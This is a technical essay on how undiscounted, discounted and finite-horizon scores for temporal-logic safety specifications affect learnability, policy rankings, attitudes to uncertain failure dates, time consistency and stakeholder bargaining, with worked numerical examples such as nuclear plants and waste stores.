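Engineers usually estimate the scores, which are probabilities and averages, from many records. Suppose a fleet of identical plants has run for 10,000 plant-years without a violation, and every plant has the same constant annual hazard h. The probability of such a record is (1 − h)^10,000, which is below 5% if h is above 0.0003. The engineers can therefore rule out hazards above 0.0003 at the usual 95% confidence level, but they can't rule out any value from 0 to 0.0003.

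| Score for G p | If h = 0 | If h = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| No violation within 100 years | 1 | 0.97 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.97 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Undiscounted | 1 | 0 |

A longer record would narrow the range for the two scores at the top, but not for the undiscounted score, which is 0 for any constant hazard above zero.

Littman and colleagues describe how this affects an agent that learns from experience. With ordinary discounted rewards, a policy that is best in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is nearly best in the real environment. LTL lacks this guarantee. Their counterexample has one good state and two actions, each of which keeps the system in that state with some unknown probability. If one probability is exactly 1 and the other is slightly lower, only the action with probability 1 can satisfy G good, and no finite number of trials is sure to reveal which action that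 is. They conclude that LTL is "too unforgiving" for learning.

Geometric LTL, in which operators expire at random, is much less sensitive. Littman and colleagues show that the sensitivity of the score is at most 1/(1 − λ)², which is 10,000 for λ = 0.99. This bound is loose for G p, where the earlier formula for a constant hazard gives a factor of about 99.

### Learning in an unknown environment

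Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that generalizes this difficulty. They use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

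They prove that an agent can meet this standard in every environment if and only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the formula is true. G p, F p, GF p and FG p do not satisfy this condition, but "no violation within 100 years" does. The argument about verdicts led to the same condition, but here it follows from what an agent can learn.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Each has a starting state g and two states, h and q, that the system never leaves. In environment 1, action a moves the system from g to h with probability p, and action b moves it from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the system stays in g. Environment 2 swaps the effects of a and b. The task is F h, and an agent that knew its environment could succeed with probability 1 by repeating the right action.

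1. The agent can tell the environments apart only if it sees the system leave g. In N samples, the probability of this is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. If the system never leaves g, the agent's data are equally likely in both environments, so it can only guess.
3. No policy does well in both. Whichever action finally moves the system out of g leads to h in one environment and to q in the other, so a policy's two probabilities of success add up to 1. For ε below 1/2, it can be near-optimal in at most one of them.
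4. In at least one environment, the agent therefore fails with probability at least ½ × (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this at or below δ, it needs N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. An agent that stops after 10,000 samples has only a 1% chance of having seen anything useful if p is one in a million. For any N the designer fixes in advance, N samples are too few if p is small enough.

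The construction works for any formula that no finite horizon decides, because such a formula has a trace along which the outcome stays undecided. For GF p, one such trace is the one where p always holds, since after any finite time p could still become false forever. Yang and colleagues relabel the states so that the system follows this trace while it remains in g, continues it in h and departs from it in q. The probability of satisfying the formula then equals the probability of reaching h. In 2021, Rajeev Alur and colleagues independently proved the weaker result that some safety property is not learnable.

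Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms, combining five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. One task was F h in an environment from the proof. They tried five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and 21 values of N between 10 and 100,000. For each combination, they ran each algorithm repeatedly to estimate how often it found a policy within 0.1 of the best. The other task was to reach a goal on a grid where the agent sometimes failed to move and some cells trapped it forever.

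For each p, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as N grew. The N needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell, and the grid and the other algorithms gave similar results. The experiments show that the dependence on p affects practical algorithms in very small environments. An agent that doesn't know p can't tell how far along the success-rate curve it is. The experiments can't show that learning is impossible, because every algorithm eventually succeeded on the first task for the plotted values of p.

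Learning is possible for a formula with a fixed horizon, but long horizons require many samples. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, states that the number of samples needed to maximise rewards over H steps is proportional to SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Under this scaling, extending the horizon from 10 to 100 steps multiplies the number of samples by a thousand. A temporal-logic task can require more because the agent also has to track its progress through the formula.

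### Why discounting makes learning possible

Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is learnable in any environment if every operator has a discount factor below 1. Their example has one safe state and two actions. One action is safe, and the other causes a violation with a small probability each time. The agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose this probability is one in a million and the discount factor λ is 0.99. Always choosing the unsafe action gives G safe an undiscounted score of 0 but a discounted score of 0.9999. An agent that only has to get within 0.01 of the best discounted score can therefore choose either action.

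Discounting therefore makes the difference between the actions too small to matter, without helping the agent find the safe one. This is reasonable for a machine that its owner will replace in thirty years. It is a problem for a system where a violation would be a catastrophe at any date, because the agent can meet its guarantee without learning which action is safe, which is what its designers most wanted to know.

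The general proof cuts the task off at a finite horizon, as in the earlier method for approximating the best policy. The horizon must be at least log ε/log λ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. With ε = 0.01, this is 459 steps for λ = 0.99, about 4,600 for λ = 0.999 and about 46,000 for λ = 0.9999. The method is impractical for long horizons because the agent may again have to remember the full history. If all operators share one discount factor, the agent can use a reward machine and a standard learning algorithm instead.

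These results are explained by a more general condition, uniform continuity. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that every such objective is learnable, though "learnable" here no longer requires the number of samples to be polynomial. The proof replaces everything after step H with one fixed continuation and then applies a known algorithm for finite horizons.

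The scores of G p fit this condition as follows:

- With a fixed horizon T, traces that agree up to T have the same value, so H = T works for every ε.
- With discounting, H = log ε/log λ works.
- Without discounting, no H works. Two traces can agree for a million years and still have values of 0 and 1.

This is the continuity assumption from the economists' theorems about infinite streams, where two streams count as close if they agree for a long time from the start. Anyone who rejects that assumption on ethical grounds therefore also gives up the general guarantee of learnability.

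The mixed score M, which gives the satisfaction probability a weight of θ, has the same problem in a milder form. In a pair of environments like Alur and colleagues' example, with the safe action swapped between them, an agent that has seen no violation cannot tell which action is safe. Whatever policy it picks, its probability of staying safe forever is at most 1/2 in at least one of the environments, so its M there is at least θ/2 below the best possible. With θ = 0.2, no learner can guarantee an M less than 0.1 below the best.

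Uniform continuity isn't necessary for learning. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that assigns 0 to a single trace with ever longer waits and 1 to every other trace. It is discontinuous at that trace, because a trace can match it for any number of steps, then depart and have value 1. But a finite Markov chain produces this exact trace with probability 0, so in their setting every policy is equally good and the objective is trivially learnable. They know of no objective used in practice that is learnable for such a reason.

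They also prove that geometric LTL is learnable, but the horizon in their proof grows quickly with the number of operators. It must be long enough that, with probability at least 1 − ε, all the operators expire together at some step. If each expires with probability 0.01 per step and ε is 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps for one operator, about 46,000 for two and about 4.6 million for three. These are upper bounds, and a better proof might reduce them.

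The theorem also covers several methods that turn an LTL formula into discounted rewards and recover the original formula in a limit. Each method is learnable for fixed discount factors, but the guarantee applies to the discounted objective, and the factors that would suit the original formula remain unknown.

### When the model is partly known

A defender of the undiscounted score can reply that these theorems are about learning, while a verifier starts with a model. If the transition probabilities are given, the algorithms described earlier compute the satisfaction probability and find a policy that maximises it. The same reply answers the demand that a record confirm satisfaction. No finite record can confirm that a system satisfies GF p, but a proof can show that it does so with probability 1. In a finite model, that proof needs only the list of possible transitions.

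The reply moves the difficulty to deciding which transitions are possible. An engineer who models a violation as impossible needs a reason other than a clean record, because a violation with a very small probability would usually leave a clean record too. Sometimes there is such a reason. A program can't write to a file if the hardware blocks all writing, and a train without an engine won't start by itself on a level track. But for a poorly understood system, "impossible" may mean only "never seen so far", in which case the evidence doesn't justify a satisfaction probability of 1.

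Another reply is that agents often know something about their environment. If an agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least m, many trials without a given transition are good evidence that it is impossible. The probability that a possible transition fails to appear in n trials is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, so log δ/log(1 − m) trials are enough to limit the probability of error to δ. With δ = 0.01, this takes about 4,600 trials if m is 0.001 and 4.6 billion if m is one in a billion. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues used such a lower bound in 2014 to give a PAC guarantee for LTL. Others have obtained guarantees from a known limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

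These assumptions are realistic for a communication protocol whose designers chose its probabilities. They are least realistic for rare accidents, where nobody knows the smallest probability. An agent that assumes too high a value for m will treat a rare accident as impossible after too few trials.

Research since 2025 has mostly weakened the guarantee or added assumptions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* gives near-optimal sample bounds for goals like GF p with a constraint, for learners that can sample transitions from any state they choose. The impossibility theorem also covers such learners, so these bounds must depend on more than the numbers of states and actions, or apply only to some environments. The paper leaves open the general case of all properties that a finite automaton can check. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues published an algorithm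 with a guarantee about regret, the total shortfall during learning. Palasamudram and colleagues object that such a guarantee still allows an agent to produce infinitely many suboptimal policies.

Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies because the allowed failure probability halves at every stage. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. They also calculate the minimum gap between the best policy and the next best, which limits how many stages the agent could need. For an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in whole percentages, the guaranteed gap is about 1 in 10⁹⁸, and the algorithm's tolerance doesn't fall below that until stage 326. The policies in their tests usually settled within a few stages, so this worst-case limit is far higher than ordinary tasks require.

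## How the three measures rank the same policies

Even an engineer with a correct model of her system has to choose a score. Policies A, B, C and D behave the same whichever score she picks, but A, B or C can rank first depending on her choice.

### Policies A to D

The table gives each policy's score for G p.

| Policy | Undiscounted | Discounted, λ = 0.97 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
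| A: 0.10 in year 1 | 0.90 | 0.903 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: 0.11 in year 100 | 0.89 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.89 |
| C: 0.1% a year | 0 | 0.969 | 0.951 | 0.905 |
| D: 5% a year | 0 | 0.382 | 0.077 | 0.006 |

With a horizon of T years, C scores 0.999ᵀ and D scores 0.95ᵀ. B's only dangerous year is year 100, so it scores 1 for any shorter horizon. The discounted column uses the earlier formula for a constant hazard, (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λh):

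- A: 1 − 0.10 × 0.97 = 0.903
- B: 1 − 0.11 × 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.11 × 0.048 = 0.995
- C: 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.001) = 0.969
- D: 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 0.382

Discounting at 0.97 puts C above A, although C is certain to fail one day and A has a 90% chance of never failing. This is because C's cumulative risk takes 106 years to pass the 10% that A risks in its first year, and by then a violation has only 4% of its original weight. C is the better choice for a machine that its owner will scrap within a century, but the discounted ranking is hard to defend if the harm would be just as bad in a thousand years.

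B ranks above A at any discount factor below the earlier figure of 0.99904, which solves 0.11 × λ¹⁰⁰ = 0.10 × λ and corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.096% a year. Even at Stern's 0.1%, among the lowest rates in use, B scores 0.9005 and A scores 0.9001.

The next table gives the order of the four policies, best first, for every discount factor and every horizon.

| Order | Discount factor | Horizon in years |
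|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, A | below 0.526 | 1 or 2 |
| B, C, A, D | 0.526 to 0.991 | 3 to 99 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.991 to 0.99904 | none |
| C, A, B, D | none | 100 to 105 |
| A, C, B, D | none | 106 to 116 |
| A, B, C, D | above 0.99904 | 117 or more |

Discount factors and horizons rank the policies the same way at both ends of the table but not in the middle. No discount factor puts C above B, while any horizon from 100 to 116 years does, because it includes all of B's one dangerous year but none of C's risk after the horizon. An engineer who picks 100 years because it is a round number would therefore rank C above B.

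### Discounting as a random horizon

The earlier reading of a discounted score as a finite-horizon score with a random horizon holds for any formula with a single G or F. Let K be a random horizon, independent of what the system does. After each step the evaluation continues with probability λ and stops with probability 1 − λ. K then equals k with probability (1 − λ)λᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it is at least n with probability λⁿ. The proof for G p takes two steps:

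1. Take a trace that first violates p at step n. The violation counts only if K is at least n, which has probability λⁿ. The trace therefore passes with probability 1 − λⁿ, which is its discounted value.
2. Now average over the traces that the policy produces. Since K is independent of the violation time N, E[1 − λᴺ] = Pr(N > K).

The weights in the earlier average of deadline probabilities are therefore the probabilities of the possible horizons. For F p, let M be the first step at which p holds. The same argument gives E[λᴹ] = Pr(M ≤ K).

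The satisfaction probability S is the limit of Pr(N > T) as T grows, so the discounted score also tends to S as λ goes to 1. For any ε > 0, there is a T large enough that Pr(N > T) is at most S + ε. The random horizon is T or less with probability 1 − λᵀ⁺¹, so the discounted score lies between S and S + ε + (1 − λᵀ⁺¹). With T fixed, the last term goes to 0 as λ goes to 1. The result for F p follows by applying the same argument to G ¬p and subtracting from 1.

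*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this equivalence as a philosophical justification for discounting, because the agent may die at any step and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

With λ = 0.97, the horizon averages 32 years, but half the time it is less than 23 years, and about one time in twenty it is 98 years or more. Replacing the horizon with its average would change the scores. D scores 0.19 with a fixed horizon of 32 years but 0.38 with discounting, because it often survives the short horizons.

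The equivalence fails when one temporal operator contains another. Suppose p holds at even-numbered steps and every operator has λ = 0.97.

| Formula | Plain LTL | Discounted LTL | One random horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF p | true | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| FG p | false | 0.03 | 0.51 |

On a trace that ends at step K, both formulas are true exactly when p holds at the last step, so with one random horizon each has a value equal to the probability that K is even. As λ goes to 1, the discounted values go to 1 and 0, matching plain LTL, while the random-horizon values both go to 1/2.

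Geometric LTL draws a separate random horizon for each operator, independently, but this doesn't restore the equivalence either. Suppose p holds for ten steps, fails once, holds for another twenty and then fails for good. A block of steps where p holds satisfies FG p if it starts within F's horizon and is long enough for G's. The early block does so with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 0.26, and the later one with probability 0.97¹¹ × (1 − 0.97²⁰) = 0.33. Discounted LTL gives FG p the larger of these, 0.33. Geometric LTL gives the probability that at least one block succeeds, which is 0.40 because the early block sometimes succeeds when the later one fails.

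With a single F, these two quantities are equal. Any horizon that reaches a later occurrence of p has already reached the first, so later occurrences never increase the chance of success.

The equivalence also fails when "and" joins two operators. In the earlier example "G p and F ¬p", with p ending in year 23, discounted LTL gave about 0.50 and two independent horizons gave 0.25. With one shared horizon the value is 0, because exactly one of the two parts is true on any finite trace. Before explaining a discounted score to the public as "the chance of success before we switch the system off", an engineer should therefore check that the specification has only one temporal operator.

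### Uncertain dates

A score also implies an attitude to uncertainty about when the violation will happen. For example, it determines how a violation that is certain to happen in year 50 ranks against one that is equally likely to happen in year 1 or year 99.

| Score for G p | Certain in year 50 | Year 1 or year 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.97 | 0.782 | 0.490 |
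| Horizon 40 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Horizon 60 | 0 | 0.5 |

At λ = 0.97, the discounted scores are 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ for a certain violation in year 50 and 1 − (0.97 + 0.97⁹⁹)/2 for an even chance of a violation in year 1 or year 99. Both options give 49 safe years on average, so someone who counts safe years without a discount is indifferent. Someone who discounts at 0.97 prefers the certain date. She considers the gamble about as bad as a certain violation in year 22, so she would accept a violation 28 years earlier on average to be sure of its date. At λ = 0.999 the scores are 0.0488 and 0.0477, and the preference nearly disappears.

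An evaluator with a 60-year horizon prefers the gamble, even though it may bring a violation next year. She counts a certain violation in year 50 as complete failure, so an earlier violation would be no worse. A fixed horizon gives a controller the same reason to gamble whenever cautious actions can no longer prevent a violation before the deadline.

The undiscounted score creates this incentive on a larger scale. A policy that fails in year 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise never fails scores 0.01, which ranks it above C, even though C lasts a thousand years on average. With λ = 0.97, that policy scores 0.04 and C scores 0.97.

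An evaluator may also care how the possible failure dates are spread around their average. Suppose one system fails in year 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise in year 60, while another fails in year 40 with probability 0.8 and otherwise in year 90. Both have an average failure date of year 50 and the same variance. At λ = 0.97 they score 0.72 and 0.75, so discounting favours the second system, which has no small chance of an early failure. *Decision Making When Things Are Only a Matter of Time* shows that the signs of a discount function's successive derivatives determine such preferences, and this one comes from the third derivative. The preference seems sensible for safety, but neither a count of safe years nor the satisfaction probability can express it.

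Economists have studied uncertain dates mainly for rewards. *Time Preference* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1982) gives conditions under which a reward x at a known date t has the value βᵗu(x), where β is a discount factor. The conditions are that larger and earlier rewards are better, small changes matter little, and delaying two rewards equally does not change which is better. The usual way to extend this formula to uncertain dates is to take its expected value.

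Since βᵗ falls steeply at first and then levels off, moving a reward earlier adds more value than delaying it by the same amount removes. Anyone who maximises expected discounted value must therefore prefer an uncertain date for a reward to a certain date with the same average. In temporal logic this applies to F p. At λ = 0.97, reaching a goal in year 50 is worth 0.22, while an even chance of reaching it in year 1 or year 99 is worth 0.51. An evaluator using this discount factor thus prefers uncertain dates for successes but certain dates for violations, when the average date is the same.

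In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) found that almost all the subjects in their experiment violated the prediction that people always choose the more uncertain date for a reward. An earlier version, *Time Lotteries* (2018), gives the details. In one of five similar questions, subjects chose between $15 in two weeks and a gamble that paid $15 in one week with probability 0.75 and in five weeks with probability 0.25. Only 2.9% of the group with longer delays, and 9.9% of the group with shorter ones, chose the more uncertain date every time. The experiment involved small sums over a few weeks, so it is weak evidence about reactors. But it shows that a person's λ for known dates need not predict her choices between uncertain ones.

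DeJarnette and colleagues therefore generalise the formula to the expected value of φ(βᵗu(x)), where φ is an increasing function. The ranking of known dates stays the same, and the curvature of φ sets the attitude to uncertain ones. If φ is the logarithm, the value is t log β + log u(x), and only the average date matters. If φ is more concave than the logarithm, a certain date is better. (The earlier derivation of the discounted score excluded this freedom because it assumed stationarity for gambles over dates as well as for known dates.)

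The generalisation works badly on an unending run. With the logarithm, never reaching the goal has the value minus infinity, so any policy with even a tiny chance of never reaching it also scores minus infinity. More generally, DeJarnette and colleagues point out that over unlimited time, no discount function with values between 0 and 1 can fall forever and be concave throughout. Similarly, for violations, if a later violation is always better and having none at all has a finite value, the utility must level off for later dates. At some point the evaluator must then prefer a certain violation date to a gamble with the same average date. Part of the discounter's caution therefore comes from giving "never" a finite value, so some of it would remain under any other discount function.

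Another difficulty arises when rewards differ in size. Suppose one coin toss gives either a large reward soon or a small one later, and another gives either a small reward soon or a large one later. Most people would presumably choose the first toss, a preference that DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience. They prove that, in a very broad class of models, anyone who even once chooses a certain date over an uncertain one with the same average must violate stochastic impatience in some case.

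Pan (2022), in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries*, shows that expected utility can accommodate both preferences if people have some "future bias". A person has future bias if she is indifferent between a small reward soon and a larger one later, but prefers the sooner one when both are delayed equally. Exponential discounting rules this out, so accommodating both preferences requires a different discount function, which can make a person's preference between the same two rewards change as time passes.

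### Consistency over time

A plan that looks best today may look wrong in fifty years, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Robert Strotz asked in 1955 which discount functions prevent this. If an event's weight depends only on how far in the future it is, only exponential discounting does. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) states this result in a form that includes a discount rate of zero, so the undiscounted evaluator is also consistent.

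For G p, the order of the policies does not change after k safe years, because the penalty for every possible violation grows by the same factor, 1/λᵏ. A violation in year n has a penalty of λⁿ today and λⁿ⁻ᵏ after k safe years, when it is only n − k years away.

If the horizon moves forward with the calendar, the ranking of two policies can reverse without any new information. If A and B are delayed by fifty years, their dangerous years are 51 and 150. With a horizon of 100 years, A scores 0.90 and B scores 1, so an engineer chooses B. After fifty safe years, her horizon reaches year 150. A still scores 0.90, but B now scores 0.89, so she switches to A. She would have kept B if her horizon had stayed at year 100.

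Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a time-inconsistent agent never collects a reward. The agent can stop at any step, and the reward is 1/2 if it stops at once, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. With a moving horizon of two steps, the agent always sees a larger reward one step ahead, so it plans to stop at the next step, but when it gets there it makes the same comparison and postpones again. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.97 per step stops after four steps and collects 5/6. An agent that doesn't discount is also time-consistent, but it has no best time to stop because waiting always raises the reward, so consistency alone doesn't prevent endless postponement.

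Lattimore and Hutter add that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom behave this badly, presumably because few games reward this kind of waiting. Safety problems may reward it more often, since postponing a risky repair usually looks good over a short horizon.

Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe human choices, also causes reversals. It gives an event n years away a weight such as 1/(1 + n), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose an operator must dismantle a plant in either year 10 or year 11, with a 10% risk of a leak in year 10 and an 11% risk in year 11. Today the weighted risks are 0.10/11 = 0.0091 and 0.11/12 = 0.0092, so the operator plans for year 10. When year 10 arrives, they are 0.10 and 0.11/2 = 0.055, so the operator postpones. With exponential discounting, the operator compares 0.10 with 0.11 × λ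 however far away the date is, so an operator with a λ above 0.91 plans for year 10 and keeps to it.

*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* separates three conditions that people tend to run together. For evaluations of violation dates, they are:

- Stationarity: at a given moment, delaying every possible violation equally doesn't change the ranking.
- Invariance: the ranking depends only on how far away the violations are, not on today's date.
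- Consistency: the ranking of the same calendar dates stays the same as time passes.

Any two of these imply the remaining one.

| Score for G p | Stationarity | Invariance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential discounting | yes | yes | yes |
| Horizon fixed at year T | no | no | yes |
| Horizon that moves forward | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, from today | no | yes | no |

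Stationarity compares two rankings made at the same moment, so violating it does not by itself imply a change of mind. The fixed horizon violates stationarity and is still consistent. An operator who discounts hyperbolically can also be consistent if she keeps counting delays from the day she made the plan. She then gives up invariance, so two identical plants with different starting dates may need different decisions.

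For sums of rewards, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent that can change its weights at every step is consistent in every environment exactly when each new set of weights is proportional to the original set over the remaining steps. They also prove that an agent that departs slightly from this rule, for example because its discount factor has rounding errors, loses little by its original standards.

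Exponential factors don't guarantee consistency for every formula in discounted LTL. An agent that maximises "G p and F ¬p" with λ = 0.97 should end p after 23 years. If it evaluates the formula afresh each year, the best date is always 23 years away, so it never ends p and the whole trace has the value 0. To end p on time, it has to keep counting from the original starting date, which the reward machines of Alur and colleagues allow. The undiscounted tail properties GF p and FG p don't have this problem, because dropping the past never changes whether they hold.

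Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) take the same approach to other kinds of discounting in reinforcement learning. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, they let the policy depend on the time step, so the agent keeps pursuing the objective it had at the start. On Atari games, their agents outperformed those of an earlier method that ignored the time step. Designers can therefore avoid reversals in software by fixing the starting date. This is harder for institutions, because a regulator fifty years from now can set a new starting date whatever her predecessor decided.

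### Bargaining over specifications

So far, a single evaluator has chosen the score. Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI thesis proposes that diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications for powerful AI systems. It also calls for researchers to suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions" for training systems with several objectives.

John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining solution in 1950. The disagreement point gives the utility each party would get if the talks failed. The solution is the option with the largest product of the parties' gains in utility over that point.

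Suppose townspeople want a nuclear plant never to leak, and another group speaks for the people who will live near its waste store. The budget allows two policies. "Plant first" gives the plant a hazard of 0.2% a year, but the store is certain to leak in year 100. "Store first" gives the plant a hazard of 0.5% a year and delays the store's leak to year 400. Each party's utility is the score of its own specification, and the disagreement point is 0 for both. Each product in the table has the plant's score first.

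| Score | Plant first | Store first |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.97 | 0.939 × 0.952 = 0.895 | 0.861 × 1.000 = 0.861 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.999 | 0.334 × 0.095 = 0.032 | 0.167 × 0.330 = 0.055 |
| Horizon 50 | 0.905 × 1 = 0.905 | 0.778 × 1 = 0.778 |
| Horizon 200 | 0.670 × 0 = 0 | 0.367 × 1 = 0.367 |

With satisfaction probabilities, the Nash product is 0 for both policies, so it ranks them equally. It would be 0 even if only one party's specification faced a persistent hazard, because the other party's score would be multiplied by 0. A single requirement that no policy can meet forever would therefore keep everyone else's scores from affecting the choice of policy.

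Discounting or a finite horizon produces a decision, but which group's policy wins depends largely on the choice of λ or T. The townspeople's policy wins if λ is below about 0.978, and the other group's wins if it is higher. A 50-year horizon excludes the store from the comparison, while a 200-year horizon makes it decisive. With a horizon of 400 years or more, the store fails under both policies, so they tie at 0 again. The Safeguarded AI thesis calls for finite-horizon guarantees, so its stakeholders would have had to agree on T before they could bargain over anything else, and each group would have known which T favored it.

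The parties can avoid having to agree on λ if each uses its own. Nash's solution allows this because it doesn't require them to measure utility on a common scale. If the townspeople use 0.97 and the other group uses 0.999, the products are 0.089 for "plant first" and 0.284 for "store first". "Store first" has the higher product because switching to it from "plant first" more than triples the more patient group's score and lowers the townspeople's by only 8%. But each party would then have a reason to misstate its discount factor.

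If we let λ go to 1, as in the earlier tie-break between C and D, we compare the products of the average times to violation, which are 500 × 100 = 50,000 for "plant first" and 200 × 400 = 80,000 for "store first". This rule is not neutral between the groups, because it gives no weight to the townspeople's impatience.

A disagreement point of 0 fits a case where failed talks lead to something as bad as an immediate leak, such as an operator building the plant without any safeguards. If nobody builds the plant when talks fail, "the plant never leaks" holds with probability 1, and no agreement can improve on that. The parties can then gain from an agreement only if their utilities include the plant's benefits, such as its electricity.

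A group could instead add up its members' discounted scores, but its decisions may then be inconsistent over time. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that people with constant but different discount rates can have a collective rate that isn't constant. If half the members use an annual discount factor of 0.97 and half use 0.999, the weight the group gives an event falls by 1.6% over the first year of delay but by only 0.2% between years 100 and 101. Suppose that postponing a dangerous job by a year raises its risk from 10% to 10.1%. A century in advance, the group plans to do the job on time, but when the day comes it votes to postpone, even though no member's discount factor has changed.
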